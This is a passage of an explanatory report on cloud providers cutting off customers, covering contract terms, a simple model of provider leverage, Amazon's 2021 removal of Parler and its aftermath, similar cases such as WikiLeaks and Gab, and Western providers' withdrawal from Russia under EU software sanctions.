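# When cloud providers cut off customers: what the cases show about the power of compute owners

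## What does it mean for a cloud provider to have leverage?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A company that wants to run a website, store its records or train an AI model can buy and house its own machines, or it can pay to use those of a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The company is paying for compute, the processing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centres) that software and AI models run on. A compute owner, usually a cloud provider, is a company that owns or controls data centres and rents out their capacity.

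An owner can also stop renting. A cut-off occurs when a provider suspends, restricts or ends service to an existing customer. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in January 2021. Western providers restricted or ended their business in Russia from 2022. Microsoft disabled some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, and several companies lost software or hosting after governments put sanctions on them or their owners. A cut-off is discretionary if the provider chooses to act and the law does not require it, and compelled if the provider acts to obey a law, a sanction or a government order, or for fear of breaking one.

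These episodes may show what compute owners could do to AI companies, to the businesses and agencies that use AI models, and to governments. But "power" can mean several things here, so it helps to settle first what a customer rents, what it loses in a cut-off, and when the prospect of that loss would make it do what the provider wants.

### Who owns the capacity

Three American companies sell most cloud infrastructure. Worldwide spending on it reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each, then SpaceX (which bought the AI company xAI earlier in the year) with 3%. The AI company Anthropic and CoreWeave, a newer provider, had 2% each.

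That puts the big three's joint share at 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports a share of 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, so the newcomers have so far only brought it back to its level of three years ago. Over that period, the market has grown to about two and a half times its earlier size.

Europe depends more heavily on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) puts their share of the European market at more than 72%. European rivals have grown since, but in November 2026 they were still a fraction of the Americans' size, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). In Britain, 95% of public bodies spent money on the large American clouds in 2023/24, or 99% counting software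 that runs on them, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). The British competition regulator found that AWS and Microsoft hold entrenched market power, but it settled for voluntary commitments from them.

These percentages don't measure leverage. If AWS has 26% of the market, nearly three quarters of the world's cloud spending goes to other providers, so a customer that AWS drops has many alternatives, at least on paper. Revenue share doesn't show which of them have spare machines this week, or how long the customer would take to rebuild its systems there. Market share matters more when several providers refuse the same customer at about the same time. A customer that all three refuse must look among the sellers of the remaining 39% of the world market, or less than 28% of the European one.

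### What the customer rents, and what stops

At the lowest level, a customer rents storage and raw machines. The machines are usually virtual, each a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one, and the customer installs its own software on them. At a higher level, the customer can rent finished software, such as email and office programs, which the provider writes and runs. The customer can also rent the use of an AI model, in which case its program sends text to a model on the provider's machines and gets an answer back.

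Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* (2024 version) describes what happens when Microsoft disables a subscription, the arrangement under which a customer rents machines and storage. Microsoft releases the virtual machines and their temporary internet addresses, makes the storage read-only and turns off the other services. The customer can still copy its data out or delete it, but can't create or change anything. Microsoft permanently deletes everything after 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription. The customer's website therefore goes offline at once, but the customer can save its data if it finds somewhere else to store it and finishes copying before the deadline.

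When a provider cuts off finished software, the customer's staff lose their tools as well as their files. Once a Microsoft 365 business subscription is disabled, only the customer's administrators can reach the data. For Windows 365, its rented desktops, Microsoft keeps a cancelled subscription in the disabled stage for 90 days in most cases and deletes the data within 180 days of cancellation. These rules are for customers who cancel or let their subscriptions lapse, and a customer whom the provider cuts off may get less. Even a complete export is only an archive, because the mail program belongs to the provider. Christakis notes that day-to-day work at the Indian oil company Nayara Energy suffered immediately when Microsoft suspended Outlook and Teams there in July 2025.

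Access to an AI model is the easiest cloud service for a provider to cut off. The customer's program sends a key, a long string of characters that identifies it, with every request. Once the provider revokes the key, the next request fails. The customer often has little data to recover, but it loses the behaviour of a particular model, which it may have built a product around. If a rival sells a similar model, switching might take an afternoon. If the customer has paid to adapt a model that exists only on the provider's machines, it can't take the adapted version elsewhere.

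Providers can also see more at this level. Google (2025) runs automated tools to check for abuse of its AI services, and may log a customer's prompts when the tools find signs of it. Microsoft's *For Online Services* lets the company limit access to its AI services when it has a reasonable basis to believe that the customer's use or the model's output breaks the rules. A provider of bare machines generally knows much less about what runs on them, although Google reserves the right to review applications and data when it investigates a possible violation. Visibility affects leverage because a provider can hardly set conditions on conduct it cannot observe.

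The most direct way for a cloud provider to cut off a customer is to suspend its account. A single account often holds the customer's machines, storage and keys, and sometimes its backups too.

### What the contract allows

Standard contracts give providers wide discretion. The acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with the service. AWS (2021) bans six things: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating the rights of others, threatening or encouraging violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. AWS can change the list by posting a new version. Google's (2025) list begins similarly. "Violating the rights of others" could cover a lot, and the provider is the first to judge what it covers. In that judgement, AWS may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including any processes the customer has for finding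 and removing banned content, so a customer can bargain by promising to police itself better.

AWS, Google and Microsoft can all suspend a customer immediately in some circumstances. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend any or all services immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent. It may also do so for a material breach or an unpaid bill, and the customer still owes any fees it incurs while suspended. Google's terms of October 2025 allow a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy before suspension, but another clause permits immediate suspension for breach of a list of restrictions that includes using the service in violation of the same policy. In a subscription agreement last updated in March 2019, Microsoft agrees to give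 notice unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately, and to suspend only "the minimum necessary part" of the service.

Ending the contract without giving a reason takes longer. AWS must give at least 30 days' notice, and so must Google for its cloud platform. Both promise 12 months' notice before they withdraw a major feature. But AWS may terminate immediately if a breach can't be remedied, if a suspended customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, or in order to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Because a request is not an order, a provider that acts on one is making a choice, though it may look compelled from outside. The difference between suspending and terminating also matters, and Amazon and Parler later argued about it in court.

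What happens to a customer's data depends on how the contract ends. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the data for 30 days and lets customers who have paid their bills retrieve it. It makes no such promise when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Google's customers lose access to their data when the contract ends, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. If a customer doesn't resolve a suspension within 60 days, Microsoft may terminate the contract and then delete the data without a retention period.

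A customer that thinks it was wronged can sue, but all three companies' published contracts limit damages to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Microsoft's also explicitly excludes business interruption. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, and governments and big AI developers (companies that train AI models) are likely to do so. The published contracts are therefore a better guide to the position of a mid-sized business than to theirs.

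### Refusing, stopping and changing

Cloud providers certainly have the power to refuse to serve a customer. The contract grants it, and using it takes a notice and a few commands. But that may not amount to enormous power over their customers.

Stopping a customer altogether is much harder, because a company that moves to a competitor over a weekend has only been refused service. To be stopped, a customer must be unable to move, because no other provider will take it, none has the capacity, it can't afford the move, or it runs out of money during the move. This depends mostly on people other than the provider.

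Of these powers, this report uses "leverage" only for the ability to change what a customer does by withdrawing service or threatening to. A provider may be able to put a customer out of business and still have no leverage over it, if the customer would rather close than comply. A provider can also have leverage that outsiders never see it use, because the customer gives in after a phone call. People often claim that cloud providers have leverage when they have shown only that providers can refuse service.

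### A simple model

Suppose a customer loses *d* dollars for every day its service is down. Its exit time, *T*, is the number of days it needs to restore the service with another provider or on its own machines. Moving costs a further *M*, for engineers, new contracts and copying. A cut-off then costs it

*L* = *d* × *T* + *M*.

The provider now makes a demand, and the customer thinks that refusing would lead the provider to carry out its threat with probability *p*. Refusing therefore costs the customer *p* × *L* on average. A customer that cares only about money will accept any demand that costs less than this.

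Suppose a cut-off would cost a company $2 million a day for the 30 days it needs to recover, plus $10 million to move to another provider. Its total loss would be $70 million. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at 50%, it will accept demands that cost it up to $35 million. If the same company could recover in 5 days, its loss would fall to $20 million and the most it would concede would fall to $10 million, even with the same contract and a provider of the same size.

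Advance notice reduces the provider's leverage much as a short exit time does. If the company with the 30-day exit time gets 30 days' warning, it can move while the old service is still running. It avoids the outage and has to pay only the $10 million for the move, so at 50% it will concede no more than $5 million. In this example, the right to suspend at once gives the provider seven times the leverage of the right to terminate on 30 days' notice.

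The model is incomplete, partly because daily losses are rarely constant. A hospital may suffer most in the first hour, and a social network in the third week, when its users have settled elsewhere. The model also leaves out the permanent loss of any data the customer can't retrieve. Finally, the customer may value the conduct at issue far above its worth in dollars, particularly if that conduct is the whole point of the business.

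The model also assumes that complying removes the threat. If the customer expects a cut-off with probability *q* even after it complies, complying only reduces the risk, and the most the customer will give up is (*p* − *q*) × *L*. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 40%, the $35 million falls to $7 million. At the extreme, a provider that must cut off a sanctioned company whatever the company does has no leverage over it, even though the cut-off would do the full $70 million of damage.

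### Whether the threat is believable

The value of *p*, which has so far been left unexplained, depends on the provider's own costs, and the obvious ones are small. Suppose the company in the example pays AWS $12 million a year. Haranas puts AWS's annual run rate at $184 billion, so the lost fees would be less than 0.01% of its sales. If the company sued and won, the usual cap would limit its damages to $12 million, even though it lost $70 million, and the exclusions would probably rule out recovering most of that loss anyway.

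When a provider cuts off a customer, the greater harm to its own business is that its other customers start to wonder whether they are next. Providers showed how seriously they take this in 2025, after European politicians began to worry that Washington could order American clouds to shut off European customers. Christakis recounts that within a few months, Microsoft, Google, AWS and Oracle had all announced new European commitments or services meant to keep running through a political crisis. These included sovereign clouds, which are designed to make it hard for a foreign government to read customers' data or stop the service.

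Continuing to serve a customer can also hurt a provider. It may face legal liability, a staff revolt, or public anger at what the customer is doing on its machines. It will carry out a threat to cut the customer off when continuing looks worse than stopping. Threats should therefore be most believable against small, unpopular customers whom other customers don't see as similar to themselves, and least believable against a large customer in good standing, such as the ministry of a friendly government. The cases offer some chance to check this prediction.

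### Four questions for every case

The model says what to look for in a cut-off, and the same four questions apply to each of them.

- Who decided? If the provider chose freely, the case is evidence about providers. If a government left it no choice, the case may tell us more about governments.
- What did the customer lose? Losing email for three days is a different matter from losing the machines on which the whole business runs, and a restriction on a few services may leave most of the customer's work untouched.
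- How long was the exit time? The clock runs until the service works again somewhere else. A press release announcing a new host doesn't stop it.
- Did the customer's conduct change? This is the direct test of leverage and usually the hardest question to answer. A customer may change in order to win back its old provider, to satisfy a new one, or for reasons that have nothing to do with either. It may also have given ground before the cut-off, while the provider was still only threatening, so one has to look at its conduct on both sides of the date.

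## What did Amazon's removal of Parler in 2021 do to Parler?

Parler was a social network that worked much like Twitter and appealed mainly to American conservatives. John Matze founded it in 2018 with Jared Thomson and Rebekah Mercer, a wealthy investor. It rented its servers from AWS under the standard contract and earned all its income from advertising. It grew fast around the November 2020 presidential election. In his sworn statement as chief executive, *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion*, Matze (2021) said that by early January 2021 Parler had more than 15 million accounts and about a million new downloads a day.

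Parler moderated lightly. It didn't screen posts before they appeared. When users reported a post, a "jury" of trained users, some of them volunteers, voted on whether to remove it. Parler said in its guidelines it wanted to keep removals to a minimum, and many people joined for that reason.

### Two months of warnings

On 17 November 2020, Amazon sent Parler two examples of violent posts and asked whether they broke Parler's rules. Two days later, Parler replied that it had passed one of them to its "regular contact for investigation". Over the next seven weeks, Amazon reported more than 100 other posts, according to Amazon Web Services' *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). They included calls to assassinate politicians, shoot police officers and kill Black and Jewish people. Parler took down posts that Amazon reported, but Amazon complained that Parler was often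 slow and sometimes needed several reminders.

In its reply brief, Parler (2021), the company argued that Amazon had never called the posts a breach of contract before 9 January. It didn't defend the posts themselves. Amazon flagged nothing between 19 December and 8 January, and on 6 January it told Parler to consider its latest complaint "resolved". Amazon had also been trying to sell Parler more services. In September it offered financing through a programme for startups. On 10 November, a week before the first warning, Matze met Amazon representatives to discuss moving Parler to Amazon's own database, which would have made it much harder for Parler to move to another provider. In December, writing about abuse reports, an account manager told Parler that Amazon was "definitely in this journey with you".

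Amazon asked Parler to deal with particular posts and explain its procedures, but didn't say what would happen if Parler failed to improve. Parler therefore had little reason to think a cut-off was likely. It deleted posts but left its moderation system largely unchanged.

### The shutdown

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump who wanted to overturn the election stormed the US Capitol. Twitter banned Trump on 8 January. Many people expected him to join Parler, and so many signed up that its software failed on and off for seven hours. A backlog of 26,000 reports of possibly violent posts built up. Amazon's technical staff stopped helping at about 4 p.m. Pacific time that day, according to Matze.

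Google removed Parler's app from its store on 8 January 2021. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, announced that the company would not "cave to pressure", and Apple removed the app on 9 January. That same day, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 10 January, a little over a day later. Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it.

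Parler then offered far more than it had in the previous two months. It told Amazon it would start using machine learning to screen posts before the public saw them, and raised the possibility of buying Amazon's image-recognition software to help. It also worked through its backlog of reports. According to Parler's brief, only about 1,000 remained when the servers went off, although Matze gives a similar figure in his declaration for 13 January, three days later. Matze says that on a call that Sunday night, Amazon's team insisted that the decision was final. Parler went offline during the night.

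Amazon's threat to cut Parler off, together with simultaneous pressure from Apple and Google, seems to have produced concessions within 48 hours. But by then Amazon had stopped bargaining and didn't want the concessions, so it could no longer use the threat to change what Parler did.

### Who decided, and why then

Amazon cut Parler off at its own discretion, as no law or government order required it. Amazon Web Services argued that Parler's users might organise more violence before the presidential inauguration on 20 January, and pointed out that some were calling for people to burn Amazon's delivery trucks.

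Parler alleged two other motives. One was pressure from staff. A group called Amazon Employees for Climate Justice demanded on 9 January that the company drop Parler, and Amazon did so the same day. The other was a wish to protect Twitter, a larger customer, from a growing rival. The evidence for a plot with Twitter was very weak, as the judge found. Staff pressure is more plausible, at least as one influence among several.

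In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, two lawyers disagree about why Amazon removed Parler. Venkat Balasubramani notes that providers often leave up content that plainly breaks their rules, and thinks the news and public relations drove Amazon's choice. Goldman replies that Amazon faced real legal risk. Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from most liability for what users post, does not protect them against federal criminal charges. These explanations could both be right. Amazon had known about posts of this type since November, but hosting them became much riskier after 6 January.

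### What the court decided

Parler sued on 11 January and asked for an order restoring its service while the case went on. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Parler had made three claims:

- **Antitrust.** Parler said that Amazon had acted to reduce competition with Twitter. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, so Parler had to show an agreement. It had no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had even discussed it. Parler also complained that Twitter carried similar posts, but Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's feed and so couldn't have suspended it.
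- **Breach of contract.** Parler relied on clause 7.2(b)(i), under which either side could end the contract for a material breach if the other failed to cure it within 30 days of notice. Amazon relied on section 6, which let it suspend a customer in breach immediately upon notice.
- **Interference with business.** Parler said that Amazon had wrongfully damaged its relationships with its users. This claim required an improper purpose or improper means, and using a contractual right in good faith is neither.

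Parler's strongest claim was breach of contract. Amazon insisted that it had only suspended the account, while Parler pointed out that a company planning a temporary suspension doesn't offer to help its customer leave. Judge Rothstein thought the difference didn't matter at this stage, because clause 7.2(b)(ii), directly after the one Parler had quoted, let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler hadn't denied that its users' posts broke the acceptable use policy, which at the time covered even "otherwise objectionable" content.

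On this reading, a customer gets the 30 days to fix a breach only if Amazon is willing to wait, because any breach lets Amazon suspend the customer, and the right to suspend lets it terminate. Balasubramani writes that this result "felt unfair", although he accepts that such contracts are usually one-sided and that Amazon could certainly suspend at once.

Rothstein also held that the public interest did not favour making Amazon host incitement to violence so soon after the Capitol attack. But she was ruling only on whether Parler should get its service back during the case, and she dismissed none of its claims. She did not decide whether Amazon had suspended or terminated the account, or whether the cut-off would put Parler out of business. She also did not rule on Amazon's argument that Section 230 barred the antitrust and interference claims, an omission Levy notes with some relief in *District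 Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. First Amendment free speech rights were not at issue, because the amendment restricts only the government.

On 2 March, Parler dropped this case and filed another in a Washington state court, with 15 claims under state and local law. Amazon moved the case to federal court the next day. Parler wanted it back in state court, and the two sides argued over where Parler was legally a citizen, because a federal court can't hear a state-law dispute of this kind if the two sides share a home state. Both Amazon defendants had their legal home in Delaware, and a trust that indirectly owned part of Parler had a trustee there.

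In September 2021, eight months after the shutdown, Rothstein agreed with Parler and sent the case back to King County Superior Court. The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court* reported her sealed order, and a redacted version followed as *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. The order settled only which court should hear the case. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed, so it remains unsettled whether Amazon broke the contract.

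### Thirty-five days offline

On the evening of 9 January, Matze predicted that Parler would be down for less than 12 hours. He wrote that the company had prepared for a cut-off by never relying on Amazon's proprietary infrastructure, but the site was down for 35 days.

Parler put up a single static page on 17 January, using a Russian-owned service that filters out cyberattacks. Four days later, that page was still all it had (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Existing users could log in again on 15 February, but posts from before the shutdown did not reappear. Parler planned to admit new users the following week.

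The main obstacle was finding a host. At least six very large providers refused Parler, according to a court filing quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler*. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, indicated that it would refuse too. Even Epik, known for serving far-right sites that others had dropped, took on Parler's domain name but not its hosting. SkySilk, a small provider in Los Angeles, finally accepted Parler, according to PYMNTS's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*. SkySilk said it did not condone hate but did not want to be "judge, jury, and executioner" either. Mercer helped pay for the relaunch.

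The risk of attack made it harder for Parler to find a new host. Matze says that Amazon left Parler's domain-name service running for some hours after shutting off everything else, which pointed attackers to the backup data centres. Any host that took Parler had to expect the same attacks.

### When many suppliers refuse at once

Parler lost much more than its servers. Matze lists suppliers that left within days:

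- Slack, which Parler used to coordinate almost 600 jurors
- Stripe, which processed its card payments
- ScyllaDB, which supported its database and gave 30 days' notice
- Flurry, which measured how people used the app
- its public relations firm.

American Express also stopped handling Parler's payments, and Twilio and Okta, which helped run its logins, withdrew. Matze said that replacing Stripe alone would take weeks of software work.

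If Amazon's decision caused other suppliers to drop Parler, Amazon had far more power over Parler than its own servers gave it. Matze says that Slack based its cancellation on Amazon's decision, and that ScyllaDB told Parler it couldn't continue even if the accusations were "only partially true". A supplier that knows little about Parler may well assume that Amazon had investigated. But all of these companies had also watched the attack on the Capitol, and Google had acted the day before Amazon gave notice. Matze told Fox News on 10 January that every vendor had "ditched us" on the same day, which sounds more like a shared reaction to the news than a chain of companies copying Amazon. As the plaintiff, he also had a reason to blame Amazon for all the cancellations. Probably both Amazon's decision and the attack itself influenced the suppliers, but the case doesn't show how much each mattered.

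Whether hosts refuse independently matters because a site needs only one willing host. Suppose each host would refuse a site with 90% probability, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them refuse is 48% for seven hosts (0.9^7) and 4% for thirty. Independent refusals rarely keep a site offline for good, provided that enough hosts are big enough to carry it. If each refusal makes the next one more likely, asking more hosts helps much less.

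### Amazon's effect and the app stores'

Amazon's effect can be separated from Apple's and Google's because Parler lost and regained its servers and its app store listings at different times. For about a day, Parler had lost both app stores but still had its servers. People who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could visit the website. From February to May, Parler had servers again but was still missing from Apple's store. So Amazon's decision took Parler offline, and the stores' decisions mainly made it harder for Parler to gain new users.

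The app stores' bans lasted longer. Apple rejected Parler again on 25 February, citing racist posts and Nazi symbols, and let it back on 17 May, 128 days after removing it. Google didn't let it back until September 2022, almost 20 months after its own ban.

Apple also got Parler to change its product. The iPhone app that Apple approved in May blocked posts that Parler classed as hate, but the same posts remained available on Parler's website, where Apple didn't control access. Google reportedly obtained a similar promise for the Android app. There are only two big app stores, and both told Parler what it would have to do to return. Amazon offered no way back, and Parler found another host.

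### What became of Parler

Parler moderated more after its return. It announced that software and people would look for violent posts, and it added a filter that hid attacks on people for their race, sex or religion unless a user clicked through. Amazon's removal doesn't fully explain these changes, because Parler had been testing such software since November, SkySilk said publicly that it believed Parler was improving its monitoring, and Apple was still withholding its approval.

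Parler's leaders also disagreed about moderation. The board dismissed Matze on 29 January, and he said that Mercer had overruled his proposal to remove extremist content. Parler's policy chief called Matze's account misleading. Law360's *Parler Ex-CEO Wins $11M Over Ouster From Social Media Site* reports that a Nevada jury awarded Matze nearly $11.1 million in October 2026, but the award was for the stake he lost.

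Parler never regained its earlier growth. In January 2022 it had between 700,000 and 1 million active users. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15 million accounts, many of which may have been idle, but Parler was clearly no longer adding a million downloads a day. Its owners renamed the parent company Parlement Technologies in 2022 and bought a small cloud provider, hoping to sell hosting to others who feared being cut off. They sold the social network in April 2023, and the buyer closed it the same day. A year later the former parent filed for bankruptcy with more than $10 million in debt, according to Law360's *Ex-Parler Owner Files For Ch. 11 With Over $10M Debt* (2024). New owners had meanwhile bought Parler, and they reopened it in 2024.

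The 35 days offline are unlikely to explain all of this. Parler also lost its place in the app stores and its chief executive, and it faced new competitors for the same users, including Trump's own network from 2022. Still, the outage came at a very bad time. A social network is useful because other people are on it, so users who left for Gab, Telegram or MeWe in January had some reason to stay there.

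### Silenced overnight, or back within weeks?

Those who see the case as a warning about Amazon's power have a strong argument. Amazon decided in private, gave about a day's notice and took 15 million accounts offline before any court had heard from Parler. When a court did hear the case, the contract appeared to allow everything Amazon had done. Parler was offline just as it was growing fastest. It was also offline during the inauguration, the event that worried Amazon, so the cut-off lasted long enough to serve Amazon's stated purpose even though it wasn't permanent.

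Parler returned in five weeks, even though few customers could have been in a weaker position in January 2021. Its name was tied to a deadly riot, at least six large hosts had turned it down, and it had lost its payment processor. Parler had told the court that it faced "extinction", a claim that Eric Goldman's blog later called "hot air". Techdirt took the six refusals as a sign of competition, because they showed how many large alternatives to Amazon existed.

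By either account, Amazon could refuse to serve Parler. The second account seems closer to the truth about whether Amazon could stop Parler. The outage lasted five weeks because many other companies refused as well. If one large provider had agreed to host Parler on 10 January, the outage might have lasted days. But the second account makes Parler's return look too easy, since Parler had a rich backer and most small companies don't.

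### WikiLeaks, Gab and Kiwi Farms

Other unpopular sites have also come back after infrastructure companies dropped them, most of them faster than Parler.

| Site | Date | Main services withdrawn | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | December 2010 | Hosting (Amazon), domain name (EveryDNS) | Within about a day each time |
| Gab | October 2018 | Hosting (Joyent), domain name (GoDaddy) | About a week |
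| Parler | January 2021 | Hosting (Amazon) | 35 days |
| Kiwi Farms | September 2022 | Protection from attacks (Cloudflare) | Within days, then on and off for several weeks |

Amazon removed WikiLeaks while it was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, shortly after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms. WikiLeaks moved back to servers in Europe. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal also stopped handling its donations, which hurt it much more than losing Amazon's servers. In October 2011 it suspended publishing, saying the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue.

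Gab, a social network with few rules, lost its suppliers after someone who had posted there murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment, lost Cloudflare's protection after one of its targets campaigned publicly against it. Neither site gave up the conduct that had made it unpopular. Parler probably took longest to return partly because it was the largest. A network with 15 million accounts needs a host with a lot of spare capacity, while a forum or a collection of documents fits on a few machines.

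The clearest concession in these cases followed a threat that the provider never carried out. In August 2018, two months before the Pittsburgh attack, Microsoft warned Gab that it would stop hosting the site within days unless Gab dealt with two antisemitic posts. Their author deleted them. This met Microsoft's demand, which was small and clear, but didn't change Gab's general approach to moderation.

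## Who decided when Western cloud providers left Russia?

Western cloud providers took more than two years to withdraw from Russia, and governments played a much larger part than they had when Amazon cut off Parler. Amazon did that in little more than a day, and no law required it to. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In March, Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped taking new customers in Russia but mostly kept serving the ones they had. Existing business customers faced a general cut-off only in 2024, after the European Union banned the supply of certain software to Russian companies.

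### A freeze on new customers

Microsoft moved first, suspending all new sales of its products and services in Russia on 4 March 2022. It said separately that it was working "in lockstep" with the American, British and EU governments and stopping many parts of its business to comply with sanctions. In June it scaled down its Russian operations, affecting more than 400 employees, but promised to keep fulfilling existing contracts (Bass, 2022, *Microsoft scales down Russia operations, over 400 employees will be affected*, Bloomberg).

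Amazon closed AWS to new customers from Russia and Belarus over the weekend after Microsoft's announcement. According to GeekWire, Amazon published the change on 8 March, after the New York Times asked about it. A spokesman blamed "the uncertainty and lack of credit available in Russia right now". Existing customers stayed, and the largest of them were foreign companies with developers in Russia. Amazon also pointed out that it had no data centres or offices in Russia and had long refused to do business with the Russian government.

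By 10 March, Google had paused new cloud sign-ups and most of its other commercial activity in Russia (Google, 2022). It kept Search, Gmail and YouTube running.

Most customers kept their service at first. A Moscow startup that wanted a new AWS account had to look elsewhere, but one that already had an account lost nothing straight away, so it faced no deadline to leave. Some other companies went further. Nextgov's *U.S. Cloud Service Giants Take Action Against Russia* (2022) reported that IBM had suspended all its Russian business. A Russian industry official quoted in The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* said that Oracle left so abruptly that customers lost licences they had already paid for, and that distributors, integrators and customers ended up in court.

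### Sanctions, investors and a Ukrainian minister

By early March 2022, Western sanctions covered Russia's largest banks, various state-owned companies and officials, and everyone in the breakaway Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Providers had to drop these customers. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not cite any law against renting machines to an ordinary Russian retailer, so the freeze on new sales seems to have been their own choice. Sanctions still contributed indirectly by cutting major Russian banks off from Western finance, which made it harder for customers to pay. Amazon gave the lack of credit as one of its reasons.

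Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, had asked Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, to end cloud services in Russia altogether. When Google stopped new sign-ups, Fedorov announced it on Telegram, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Google Cloud Stops Registration Of New Users In Russia*. His campaign probably made it more awkward for the providers to do nothing, but none of the three did what he asked, and none publicly gave his appeals as its reason for acting.

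Investors and the public pushed the same way. Haider and Modrich (2022), writing for S&P Global on 10 March, quoted an analyst who thought it "a matter of when and not if" AWS and Azure would cut off existing customers. He estimated that leaving would cost cloud companies at most 1–2% of revenue. Another analyst warned of boycotts. But public anger doesn't explain Amazon's behaviour very well, because a company that wants to please the public usually announces what it has done, and Amazon waited until a newspaper asked.

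Haider and Modrich also found reasons for the providers to hold back. Cutting off customers with no connection to the war could breach their contracts and unsettle companies in other autocratic countries. A provider could distance itself from Russia without breaking any contracts by stopping new sales.

### Why Cloudflare stayed

Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, also faced calls to leave Russia. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, refused. He wrote in *Steps we've taken around Cloudflare's services in Ukraine, Belarus, and Russia* in March 2022 that Cloudflare had ended service to customers tied to sanctions, but that Russia needed "more Internet access, not less". He argued that a general withdrawal would barely hurt the Russian government, but would make foreign news harder to reach and expose government critics who relied on Cloudflare for protection.

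The following month, in *What Cloudflare is doing to keep the Open Internet flowing into Russia*, Prince added the example of some American firms that had stopped issuing the digital certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity and encrypt the connection. Russia responded by encouraging citizens to install a state-backed certificate, which could also let the authorities spy on them. Cloudflare's servers inside Russia were also blocking attacks before they could leave the country.

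These arguments are good ones for keeping open a network that carries news, but weaker for accounting software or factory design tools, which do little to inform the public. Cloudflare's Russian sales were minimal, so money probably doesn't explain its choice to stay. Akamai, a larger company in the same business, also stayed for similar reasons, according to DatacenterDynamics.

Within a few weeks of the invasion, the American companies IBM, Amazon and Cloudflare had made three different choices under much the same sanctions. This is the best evidence that providers had real discretion in 2022. Even internet carriers gave reasons of their own. Cogent's chief executive told Fortune (2022) that the company cut its direct connections inside Russia because it feared attackers could use them. Cogent continued to carry Russian traffic through exchange points abroad.

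### What the EU banned

In January 2024, the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024), an expert group that advises on sanctions policy, complained that even after the freeze Russia still had access to almost the full range of Western software it needed for the war, including the programs its factories used to make munitions. The group had urged governments in November 2022 to restrict that access, but they had been slow to do so.

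The EU had by then acted. Its twelfth package of sanctions, adopted on 18 December 2023, prohibited anyone under EU jurisdiction from supplying two kinds of software to the Russian government or to any organisation established in Russia. Guidance in the European Commission's *Software* (2024) lists what each kind includes:

- **Enterprise management software**, such as programs for accounting, customer records, supply chains, business intelligence and project management.
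- **Design and manufacturing software**, such as computer-aided design and the programs that turn a design into instructions for machine tools.

The ban covered software delivered through updates and cloud downloads as well as on disks, but it didn't apply to private individuals. The guidance doesn't list rented machines or plain storage. The European Commission said in *EU adopts 12th package of sanctions against Russia* (2023) that the aim was to hamper Russia's industrial capacity.

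Suppliers got about three months to wind down. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/2874* (2023) let them provide software strictly necessary to end older contracts by 20 March 2024. Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU and its partner countries had until 20 June. The ban is in Regulation 2023/2878, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Further EU Sanctions Against Russia* (2024) makes clear, though press reports often attributed it to Regulation 2023/2873, which concerns asset freezes.

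### A deadline that slipped by eight weeks

In early March 2024, Microsoft told Russian customers that it had to terminate the affected subscriptions by 20 March unless the EU issued new guidance or an authorisation. According to the letter, which BleepingComputer quotes, customers would lose the products and "any data stored in them" after that date. They had some earlier warning, because Microsoft had announced in August 2023 that it would stop renewing Russian companies' licences.

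The letter didn't name the products. The Russian news agency TASS compiled a list of more than 50, and the Russian software distributor Softline published one that it said came from Microsoft. The listed products included Power BI, which analyses business data, and Dynamics 365, which manages a company's finances and customers. Both clearly fall under the EU ban. Azure, Teams, OneDrive and Visual Studio were also listed, although the Commission's guidance doesn't mention rented machines or chat. BleepingComputer's list includes Microsoft 365 and Excel, but DatacenterDynamics reported that the sanctions did not affect Microsoft Office or Windows.

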